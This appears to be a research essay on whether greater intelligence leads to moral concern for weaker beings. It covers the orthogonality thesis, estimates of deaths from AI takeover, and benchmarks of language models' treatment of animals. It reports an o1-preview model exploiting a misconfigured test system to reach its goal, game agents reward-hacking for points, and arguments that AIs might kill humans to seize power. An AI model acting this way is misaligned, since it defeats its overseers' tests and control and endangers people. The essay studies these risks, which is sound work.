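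These results are a problem for Huemer's claim that societies are converging, and complicate Hanson's explanation. Countries with similar incomes still tend to have similar values, but growing richer did not affect values in the same way everywhere. Neighbouring countries became more alike, which fits Hopster's view that societies influence one another.

Huemer can reply that four decades is a short time. When a new idea spreads, countries agree before anyone has accepted it and again after everyone has, and they differ most about halfway through. The rejection of slavery has reached the later stage, at least in law, while acceptance of homosexuality may be in the middle. Jackson and Medvedev also found that the divergence slowed over time. But if Huemer counts both growing and shrinking differences as signs of discovery, his theory predicts very little until the process is over. The survey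 also had no questions about slavery, torture or cruelty to animals, so it provides little evidence about concern for those who can't resist.

### What Huemer's view would imply for other minds

If Huemer is right, humans learn moral truths with the same faculty they use for mathematics. An AI that was much better at mathematics might then be better at ethics too. It might also lack some of the biases that slowed humans down, and reach in days conclusions that took human reformers centuries. This would be a reason to expect a superintelligence to know that enslaving or killing people is wrong.

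It is less clear what such an AI would conclude about beings much less capable than itself. Huemer's liberalism concerns the equality of persons, and none of his historical trends concerns animals. The moral truth might be that sentient beings deserve equal consideration, as Singer believes, or that beings with greater mental abilities matter more. We can't tell which from the historical trend, because humans have never been the less capable party.

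Huemer's explanation of abolition also depends on its fourth step, that humans tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust. This generalisation describes human societies, where reformers can organise, victims can resist and most people care what their neighbours think. An AI with no equals might face none of these pressures. Even among humans, this tendency is weakest where the victims are powerless, as farm animals are. A mind could therefore discover all the moral truths Huemer believes in without acting on any of them, unless knowing what is right is enough to motivate it.

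## What human history implies about the orthogonality thesis

The possibility of knowing what is right and not acting on it is central to debates about Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. People use the thesis's name for three different claims:

- Possibility: for almost any final goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist.
- Independence: knowing how intelligent an agent is tells you nothing about what it wants.
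- Forecast: the AIs that people actually build may well lack moral goals.

### What a human trend can show about each claim

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the possibility claim by arguing that anyone who denies it for some ordinary goal has to make very strong claims. For example, they must hold that a human society with a million years and enormous resources could not build an efficient machine with that goal, which is hard to believe if the goal is making paperclips.

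The possibility claim is only about which agents could exist, so no trend towards kindness could refute it. A few capable people with cruel goals support it, however kind everyone else becomes. Armstrong's examples include Philipp Lenard, a Nobel-winning physicist who became a committed Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, the microbiologist who ran Japan's wartime experiments on prisoners.

Independence is the much stronger claim that an agent is equally likely to have a given goal at every level of intelligence. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that the word "orthogonal" encourages people to believe this claim, since many readers take the word to mean "uncorrelated". How likely an agent is to have a given goal depends on how agents come into existence, and there is no natural way to draw a mind at random from all possible minds. Bostrom himself expects some goals to be more likely than others,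 since he thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal than one with human-like values.

If capability made humans kinder, then intelligence and goals are related in at least one kind of mind. How much we can infer about other minds depends on why capability had this effect. The table uses invented numbers to show how someone might revise their confidence in three explanations after learning that humans grew kinder as they grew more capable.

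| Explanation | Confidence before | Chance of the human trend if true | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability makes any mind kinder | 20% | 90% | 31% |
| Capability makes a mind kinder only if it already has some sympathy | 40% | 80% | 55% |
| Capability has no effect on kindness | 40% | 20% | 14% |

The trend is strong evidence against the explanation that capability has no effect. But it gives little reason to prefer either of the other two explanations, because humans have sympathy and so both predict the trend. On these numbers, a mind without sympathy would still more likely than not stay unkind.

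The forecast depends on how engineers build AI. Armstrong expects a particular team to build the first advanced AIs with particular methods, aiming at a narrow range of goals, so he treats the thesis mainly as a warning to designers that intelligence alone won't give an AI good goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists several ways things could go well even if the possibility claim is true. For example, nearly all developers want an AI compatible with human life, and an AI may be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. Human history is relevant to the forecast only if it reveals a cause of kindness that these AIs would share.

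### The case that intelligence leads to moral goals

As science advanced, people noticed and partly corrected many evolved biases that had helped their ancestors survive. The philosopher David Pearce thinks the sense that my own pain matters more than yours is another such error, since no point of view has special status in science. He argues that a superintelligence able to grasp every being's experience from the inside would weigh them all impartially. His claim is about minds that can feel pleasure and pain, and he accepts that it may not apply to a paperclip maximiser. He also accepts that people can understand another being's perspective without acting on it, as the growth of factory farming shows. This is a large concession, because skilled torture also requires understanding what hurts.

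Railton (2020) argues in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that learning about ethics and learning about the world may have a common root. Infants need to predict the people around them, and they do it better once they can represent what others want and believe, instead of assuming that everyone is like themselves. By the age of three or four, without first being taught ethics as a separate subject, they question an adult's rule if they think it causes harm or is unfair. An AI might learn what matters ethically by learning to model people, much as language models learned grammar without being given its rules. Railton thinks it could do so without human feelings, provided it gave other agents' goals some weight for their own sake.

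If Railton is right, engineers could not easily remove an AI's ethical sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. He cites research on psychopaths, who tend to have trouble controlling impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. Some manipulative people do very well, but Railton thinks they live off communities of knowledge that they could not have built. Self-driving cars that shared their data would learn to drive safely much faster than cars that each kept their data to themselves for an advantage. This is a good reason to expect capable AIs to cooperate with partners who have something to teach them, but a weaker reason to expect them to care about humans who no longer have anything to teach them.

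According to Dung, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the orthogonality thesis is false if "intelligence" has the meaning that the usual argument about AI catastrophe requires. They reason that humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a machine that surpasses humans in every respect should be able to ask this too. An AI that couldn't would lack an important human ability, and it would be odd to call it a superintelligence.

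The mathematician Olle Häggström has set out a more formal argument. Its premises are that moral realism is true, that a good enough reasoner can know the moral truths, and that motivational internalism is true, meaning that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. If all three hold, a superintelligence would know what is right and would want to do it. Both views are common among specialists in the foundations of ethics. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both, though Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists.

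Moral realists can also appeal to the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Most people think he is making a mistake. Realists argue that a much better reasoner should see this mistake, and should also see that paperclips are not worth making for their own sake. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce, yet humans reflected on their inherited desires and rejected some. Realists can add Huemer's comparison of moral knowledge with mathematical knowledge.

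*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by Francis Heylighen, bases its argument on how language models work, not on moral realism. These models learn to continue human writing, which contains people's values as well as their knowledge. A model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose a condemning word. If it is asked to design an efficient paperclip factory, it won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, because hardly any human plan would continue that way.

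Heylighen thinks these values also make a model intelligent. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers, too many for any computer to check one by one against a goal. A model narrows the search to continuations that people would find sensible. Heylighen argues that an AI that discarded human values and judged every step by the number of paperclips it produced would be unable to work out what to do.

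### Understanding morality without caring about it

Dung replies that a superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. It could also question that goal, as Müller and Cannon say, but it would have no motive to change it, because a version of itself with different goals would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom makes a similar point but allows exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would make deals with it, though this would help only those it wanted to make deals with.

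Humans do change their goals, so Dung has to explain why an AI would be different. He suggests that the human equivalent of a final goal may be something like the drive to breathe, which nobody gives up through reasoning. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes a deeper difficulty with learning a final goal. Learning means correcting something against a standard, so if an agent corrects a goal against some further standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. For example, the chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen because keeping it usually helped to win games, and it would give up the queen to win.

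Petersen hopes to get round this by blending many simple values into one complex value that a machine could learn. An agent with several values might correct each in light of the others, as people seem to do when they weigh loyalty against fairness. The argument that goals don't change is therefore more convincing for an agent with a single goal, such as the paperclip maximiser, than for humans or for a system that has learned thousands of human values from text.

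In reply to Häggström, Dung explains that internalists know some people talk fluently about right and wrong and are unmoved. Internalists say that such people aren't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because they are only using the words as others do. This is a claim about what to call a moral judgement, and it doesn't give anyone a motive they lacked. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strict internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

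Bostrom answers the argument from Parfit's example by granting that the man may be irrational, but the man could still have all the planning skill that Bostrom means by intelligence. Even if anyone who fully understood morality would be moved by it, an agent might lack a faculty needed for that understanding, or have stronger desires that override it. The comparison with mathematics also fails in one important respect, because a paperclip maker has a reason to correct arithmetic errors that reduce its output, but no such reason to correct a mistaken view about whether paperclips matter.

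Current training methods give the replies some support. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward, and the system learns whatever behaviour earns more of it. Dung notes that this can make a system very good at pursuing almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have circled indefinitely, collecting points without playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether this would hold for a system that could handle the full range of real-world tasks, or for one that learned differently.

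Developers now use reinforcement learning on language models too, which weakens Heylighen's argument. In 2024, OpenAI gave its o1-preview model a hacking exercise in which the target computer had failed to start. As Yudkowsky recounts in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the model found a misconfigured part of the testing system, used it to start the target, and ordered the target to print the answer. It did no harm, but it reached its goal in a way the testers had not expected, so learning from human text had not confined it to conventional steps.

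Heylighen also holds that language models have no goals of their own and take them from users' prompts. If so, they neither want to destroy humanity nor care about it, and what they do depends largely on who gives the instructions.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that relying on AIs to become moral as they grow more intelligent requires accepting three premises: reason can discover moral truths, those truths would be good for humans if AIs applied them, and AIs would act on them. Much of the debate is about whether AIs would act on moral truths, but whether humans would benefit is just as uncertain.

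An AI that tried to maximise the total pleasure of all sentient beings might replace humans with happier machines because humans use too much space and energy. One that followed Kant would refuse to lie to rational beings or kill them, but might do little to help them flourish. The philosopher John Rawls's approach seems safer for the weak, because it asks what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it. But Hendrycks points out that people who try this exercise rarely consider that they might be cows, and AIs designing a society might overlook humans in the same way.

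### Which human causes of kindness an AI would share

An advanced AI could certainly reason consistently, but Singer's argument also requires some initial concern for others and some discomfort at treating similar cases differently. A language model may imitate both, since human writing is full of appeals to fairness. But humans mostly hold that more intelligent beings may use less intelligent ones for food, and an AI that applied this principle consistently, without favouring any species, might apply it to humans. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think humanity's moral record is bad enough that an AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

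Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, proposes a more hopeful form of consistency, in which a superintelligence might treat humans well because it hopes its own, more capable successors will treat it well. Van Belle is highly confident in this principle but offers no empirical evidence for it. Humans who expect to build a superintelligence are already in a similar position, and few of them have stopped eating chickens to set an example for it.

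Security is less likely to work the same way in an AI. Buchanan and Powell argue that it makes people more inclusive because evolution gave them a hostility that danger can trigger. An AI that did not evolve among rival bands has no obvious reason to have that response. An insecure AI might still have practical reasons to attack, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can turn you off. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, argues that AIs with only a narrow advantage over humans would be more likely to kill large numbers of them to seize or keep power. An AI with nothing to fear would lose that reason to kill people, but would not gain a reason to look after them.

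Mutual dependence would protect humans only while they were useful to AIs. Hendrycks expects AIs to cooperate with humans of similar ability, then lose interest as the gap in ability widens, just as humans rarely cooperate with ravens. Some economists' reasoning seems to offer more hope, because two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, which Yudkowsky illustrates with countries that want hot dogs and buns.

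| Country | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both save time, even though Freedonia is more efficient at everything. But the calculation assumes that Sylvania keeps its land and its people stay there. Freedonia might gain far more by taking the land. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but often took their land instead. Horses, too, did not keep their jobs by working for less hay. Humans beside a superintelligence would be in much the same position as the weaker creatures Hume imagined.

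Inherited sympathy is harder to judge. Humans probably owe much of theirs to natural selection, which favours helping a relative when

*rb* > *c*

Here *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. Humans and AIs share no genes, so *r* is zero. Hendrycks adds that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AIs. If selection among AIs did favour helping relatives, it would lead them to help one another. He also expects competition between companies and between armies to favour AIs with fewer scruples, because an AI willing to break rules when nobody will notice has more options.

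But AIs can inherit human traits in other ways. Bostrom allows that an AI copied from a human brain might keep that person's motives, though they could be lost in the copying or in later upgrades. Language models learn from people's writing, and developers then reward them for being helpful and considerate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks these pressures towards kindness are at least as strong as those that shaped humans. He gives more weight to the fact that human sympathy evolved mostly while our ancestors were not very intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness made the AI worse at its tasks, further training might eventually remove the kindness.

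Sympathy therefore has the clearest route into an AI of all the human causes of moral concern. That route depends on which texts developers train the AI on and which behaviour they reward, not on how capable the AI becomes. Researchers can already test language models for signs of concern for weaker beings.

### Whether slight concern would spare humanity

A superintelligence might protect humans even if it cared about them only slightly. In the earlier illustration, an agent starts paying to protect weaker beings when the weight it gives them exceeds the price of protection as a share of its wealth. For an AI with the resources of the solar system or more, that share could be tiny. Yudkowsky calculates that a superintelligence surrounding the sun with solar panels would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of its income by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. By the earlier rule, it would leave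 the gap if it gave humans any weight above about one part in two billion.

Christiano thinks AIs may well care at least slightly about weaker beings. He estimates that humans would spend more than a millionth of their resources on helping weak creatures get what they want. Humans are our only example of a highly intelligent species, so he finds it strange to be confident that AIs will have less than a millionth of this kindness. He also thinks that an agent with many different desires will probably have at least one kind one, and that neither evolution nor training puts much pressure on it to lose a desire that takes so few resources to satisfy. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 percent, so he is not especially reassured.

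Yudkowsky replies that an agent won't give up even a tiny share of its resources unless it has some wish to. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77.18 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, but Arnault won't send you $77.18 just because he can afford it. He corresponds to the agent in the illustration that gives others zero weight. The comparison rebuts the view that we would be safe merely because the solar system is large, but not Christiano's argument that the weight is probably above zero.

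Soares makes the different objection that "caring a little" could mean many things. He thinks that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would probably try to teach it about friendship instead of simply giving it what it wanted. An AI might likewise care about humans in a way they would hate. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives examples. The AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish that humanity be destroyed. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or alter people to suit its tastes, as humans would probably remove the most painful parasites if they redesigned nature. It might even count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber humans.

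This objection is stronger than the one about Arnault, because most ways of caring about a creature don't involve letting it live as it chooses. People who love dogs breed them, neuter them and keep them on leads. But humans would survive many of these outcomes, so the objection is a better argument that humans would lose control of their future than that they would die.

Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a year, probably by less than a month, and use well under a billionth of its eventual resources. He puts the chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep them alive at about 85 percent, which includes the possibility that somebody else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward it for doing so. He then allows a 20 percent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because several AIs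 were racing one another and none could risk a delay. This leaves a chance of about 70 percent that a slight motive exists and is sufficient.

Even so, he expects about half of all living people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent. Many of the deaths would occur during the struggle for power, when killing people could be useful to the AI and a slight preference for sparing them would do little to prevent it. Greenblatt acknowledges that these are guesses. One reader replied that the chance of an AI caring even slightly was only 10 to 15 percent. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, rather than something in between.

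Human history fits Greenblatt's distinction between restraint that requires little sacrifice and restraint that requires a lot. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares observes that horses still exist because some people like them, even though most of their work has gone. This small amount of affection was enough to save the species, but not most individual horses. Many people feel some concern for chickens too, but chickens do worse because people want to eat them. Slight concern might spare humans if they were merely in the way, but it would probably not be enough if an AI had a valuable use for their bodies or their land.

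### Hinton's mothers and infants

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, suggested that developers try to give AIs something like maternal instincts, so that they would keep caring about people after surpassing them in intelligence. He said he knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, which is a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to give AIs such instincts. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who also spoke at the conference, disagreed with the comparison and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

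Mothers and babies are a useful example because babies can't resist, bargain or punish anyone, yet most mothers make large sacrifices for them. This shows that one agent can be far more powerful and intelligent than another and still care deeply about it, but not that the superiority causes the care. Natural selection gave mothers their attachment because babies carry their genes, and hormones and social expectations help to sustain it. More intelligent mothers don't reliably love their babies more. Even this bond has often failed under pressure. For example, thousands of babies were left at London's Foundling Hospital. The bond also usually makes a woman devoted to her own children, not to weak creatures in general.

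Hinton recognises that developers would have to build the instinct deliberately, so his proposal is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. It differs from the hope that AIs will feel grateful to humans for creating them. Van Belle doubts they will, because care for one's parents seems to have developed in human societies where old people passed on useful knowledge.

If developers succeeded, they would also have to decide what kind of mother the AI should be. A good mother gradually gives up control as her child learns to manage without her. But humans might never catch up with a superintelligence, so an AI that cared about them as a mother cares about an infant could go on making their decisions for them indefinitely.

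## Whether more capable AI models show more concern for animals

All the historical evidence comes from human minds, but language models are a second case. Developers release them in many sizes and versions, standard tests measure how capable they are, and researchers can test one model in the same situation hundreds of times with its reasoning switched on or off. Animals can't resist a model, so its choices about them are relevant evidence.

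AI models are an imperfect test of whether capability itself leads to moral concern, because they learn from human writing and developers then train them to behave well. A newer model usually differs from an older one in its data and training as well as its capability, and any of these could explain why the two treat animals differently. Models also don't eat meat, so they give up less than people do when they side with animals.

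### What models say when asked

In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues tested 17 models on 1,003 everyday remarks about using animals, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classed 86 percent of the remarks as speciesist (discriminating against animals because of their species) but only 34 percent as morally wrong.

More capable models did not consistently condemn more of the remarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called 30 percent of them wrong, compared with 19 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The figure fell by about 6 percentage points with each new version of Gemini. Llama 3.3 70B condemned the most, about 53 percent, while the much larger Llama 3.1 405B condemned 31 percent. DeepSeek's reasoning model condemned 8 percentage points more than its ordinary one, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had the second-lowest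 rate of all the models.

Developers who discourage a model from lecturing users about their clothes would also lower its score, so a low score may not mean little concern for animals. The models' judgements also followed Western custom: they condemned 49 percent of the remarks about fur but only 28 percent of those about meat.

On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more speciesist attitudes, seven AI models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while Americans averaged about 3.6. But when the models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always saved one human over 100 dogs or pigs, and they favoured humans more strongly than American adults did.

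In another dilemma, medicine could go to either a human or a chimpanzee with the same mental abilities. People favoured the human, while all seven models were indifferent. When the chimpanzee had greater mental abilities than the human, five of the seven models favoured the chimpanzee. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give more weight to mental ability than to species, though the models may have answered this way because the question mentioned ability. If they are right, models already lean towards a principle that a much more intelligent AI could use against humans.

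In *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models stick to what they say. They ran more than 1,000 conversations with each of seven models. The user began with an ordinary question, such as whether all citrus-spray collars for barking dogs are much the same. The user then asked directly about animal welfare and pushed back in three more messages, for instance by arguing that higher standards would ruin farmers. Another AI model scored the replies from 0 to 1.

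| Model | Raised welfare unprompted | Kept its position under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Two of the strongest models scored highest on both measures, which is some evidence that capability helps. But Grok 4.3 kept its position less well than the older Llama 3.3. A model that keeps its position on animals may also do so on every other subject, in which case the test measures stubbornness as much as concern. The scores are also rough. A Claude model wrote the opening questions, which may have helped Claude. Three human experts who rated a sample of the conversations agreed only weakly with one another, and the AI judge's scores for keeping a position were on average 0.27 higher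 than theirs.

More capable models may therefore defend a stated position better, but there is little sign that they consistently express more concern to begin with.

### Whether models' values converge

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that models' values become more alike as the models grow, which looks like moral convergence. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome *x* an average value *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), and assumed that the chance of a model choosing *x* over *y* is

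Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* is worth 1 more than *y* on average and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 percent of the time. This formula fitted larger models' choices better, which Mazeika and colleagues took as a sign that their values were more coherent. The values of more capable models also resembled one another more closely.

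Researchers suspect that AI models agree with one another because the models learn from overlapping data. Shared data will tend to produce agreement whether or not the data is right, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they have discovered anything.

Forethought's standard for moral convergence also requires the shared values to be accurate and to motivate action. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Few people would call those values accurate. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment that tested motivation. If a model succeeded at a task, this would bring about an outcome it had ranked either high or low. AI judges that didn't know which outcome was at stake found the model's work no better when the outcome was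 one it had ranked high.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) also questioned whether models' values are coherent. They took 100 outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They then compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should choose each of the seven versions at least as often as any less attractive one. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed this test.

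| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model did worse than the middle one. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure. The result undermines the claim that values grow steadily more coherent with scale, though the test doesn't measure whether different models' values resemble each other. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found similar inconsistency when models estimated how much a person would pay for things, though those estimates concern the person's preferences, not the model's.

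### What models do when nobody mentions animal welfare

Models may express concern for animals without acting on it, as people do when they vote against cages for hens and then buy eggs from caged hens. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, tested this by having ten models book trips for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. In one of the 13 scenarios, a customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the model chooses from seven activities, including a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and a flamenco show. The researchers varied the prices, ratings and order of the activities, and recorded 156 results for each model.

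An agent that picked activities at random would avoid those that exploit animals 65 percent of the time. None of the models did better than this. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest with 64.7 percent, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 19 percent. GPT-5.5 did worse than the older GPT-4.1, which scored about 37 percent.

The comparison with random choice is disputable, though. The researchers made a harmful activity the closest match to each request. An agent that considered only the request would book that activity nearly every time and score close to zero, while one that ignored the request and chose at random would score 65 percent. A model that scored 40 percent might therefore be showing some concern for animals, or might just be bad at matching activities to requests. Nobody has tested what human travel agents would book. GPT-5.5 may have scored below GPT-4.1 because it was better at matching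 activities to requests, in which case its greater skill led to more harm to animals.

How often the models avoided the harmful option varied widely between similar activities. On average, they avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii in 83 percent of bookings, but avoided a marine park in Orlando in only 1 percent. They avoided elephant rides in Thailand 45 percent of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2 percent of the time.

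Brazilek and colleagues compared these scores with the share of public discussion of each activity that concerns animal welfare, using Google searches, news articles and Wikipedia. Models avoided an activity more often when criticism made up a larger share of the discussion (*ρ* = 0.58, *p* = .039). The total amount of criticism correlated more weakly with avoidance (*ρ* = 0.30, *p* = .32). This suggests that models learn which activities people object to rather than working out from a general principle which ones harm animals. The researchers could not confirm this with only 13 scenarios and no access to the training data. If it is right, models will tend to miss suffering that people do not yet notice, which is where a better moral reasoner would be most useful.

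These bookings give no sign that unprompted concern for animals grows with capability, and they show that a model can become much better at its job without becoming more careful about animals.

### How models respond to moral instructions

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine models drive tractors in a simulated corn harvest. Whenever an animal blocked the route, the tractor stopped and the model chose whether to drive over it, which used no extra fuel, or go round it, which usually used 2 units. The tractors had more than enough fuel to spare every animal and finish the harvest. The models understood the fuel penalties, since they almost never hit rocks, which used 10 units each.

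One briefing told the models that their score would depend on crops, teamwork and morality. It did not define morality or mention animals. Another briefing left morality out. The table shows how often each model drove over the animal.

| Model | Briefing with morality | Briefing without morality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
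| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | no comparable result |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

With the moral briefing, the rates at which models killed animals did not follow capability. Claude Haiku 4.5 is smaller and older than Claude Sonnet 5 but killed animals much less often. However, the two models that killed most often were the only two that can't reason before they answer.

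The order in the middle of the table depended on details of the briefing. When the researchers removed four lines about driving the tractor, Sonnet 5's rate fell to about 3 percent and Gemini's to about 4 percent. All seven reasoning models then killed fewer than 5 percent of the animals they met, while GPT-4o mini still killed about 99 percent. This looks more like a threshold than a steady relationship. A model may need some ability to reason before it applies a moral instruction to animals, but further capability seems to matter less than the wording of the briefing. The study provides little evidence about the newest models. Claude Opus 4.8 drove over only 0.6 percent of animals in a separate run. Brazilek and colleagues left out Claude Opus 5 because it gave no answer in 26.5 percent of encounters, apparently because of a content filter.

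Switching off a model's reasoning is a cleaner test than comparing different models, because the training stays the same. With the moral briefing, switching it off raised Haiku's kill rate from 4.5 to 94.3 percent and GPT-5 mini's from 5.4 to 60.9 percent. This supports the view that reasoning widens moral concern, but with the other briefing, both models killed more than 90 percent of the animals even when they reasoned. DeepSeek's reasoning included whether it ought to avoid a pig, but because the briefing mentioned no penalty, it concluded that "there's no downside to driving over the pig". Reasoning extended a moral aim that the briefing supplied. Similarly, consistency can extend concern only in an agent that already has some.

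Reasoning doesn't always help models act on their values. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which values they would encourage when advising someone with a personal problem, then compared their answers with the advice they actually gave. Step-by-step reasoning made the advice match the stated values slightly less well in three models and slightly better in one. None of the problems involved animals, and the study didn't measure how kind the advice was.

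It is also unclear whether the models in the tractor game spared animals for the animals' sake. Morality counted towards their score, so they benefited from restraint. Their short messages to the other driver rarely mentioned the animal's own good. GPT-5.6 Terra mentioned it most often, in 8 percent of its messages about animals. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs, which suggests that they were partly protecting the farmer's property. The moral briefing also did nothing to stop them taking a neighbour's corn, perhaps because the game never paused to prompt them about it.

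Sonnet 5 also drove over animals more often when avoiding them took more fuel, 17 percent of the time when going around took 1 unit and 38.7 percent when it took 8. In this respect it behaved somewhat like the agent in the earlier illustration, who protects weaker beings less as doing so requires a greater sacrifice.

In a second version of the travel test, Brazilek and colleagues told the models that they worked for an ethical travel company that favours trips that are good for people, animals and places. The share of bookings that avoided harming animals rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.2 gained the most, 69 to 77 points each, while the two oldest models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, gained 17 and 22. With the instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 avoided harming animals in 94 percent of its bookings.

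Newer models therefore show the clearest improvement in how they respond to moral instructions. But they also follow instructions better in general, so they might disregard animals more thoroughly if a company told them to. This makes their concern for animals depend more on whoever writes their instructions.

### Changing concern through training

Developers can also change how much concern a model shows without making it more capable. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on text that encouraged compassion for animals. They trained one copy on about 3,000 documents written by another AI, in forms such as institutional reports, and the other on a similar number of questions and answers. On a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, the first copy scored 76.8 percent and the second 40.4 percent. The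 documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text, so the comparison doesn't show that documents are a better format.

Training on a few thousand documents made models more compassionate towards humans, whom the documents never mentioned, but had no significant effect on their scores on a test of general ability. This is a problem for Heylighen's argument that a language model's intelligence and values come together, since the training changed the models' values apparently without changing their intelligence.

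The effect mostly disappeared after the researchers trained both copies on 5,000 ordinary examples unrelated to animals, with scores of 52.2 and 51.7 percent. Companies train models on far more ordinary examples than this, though they could also use far more documents about animals. The experiments covered only one small model, and larger models might retain the effect longer.

In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), researchers disabled safety features inside models or steered the models towards claiming to be conscious. Both changes led the models to attribute more mind to chatbots and other technology than people do, while their estimates for animals rose the least. This raises the possibility that AIs would extend concern to other AIs more readily than to animals or humans, although a model could attribute a mind to something without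 caring about it.
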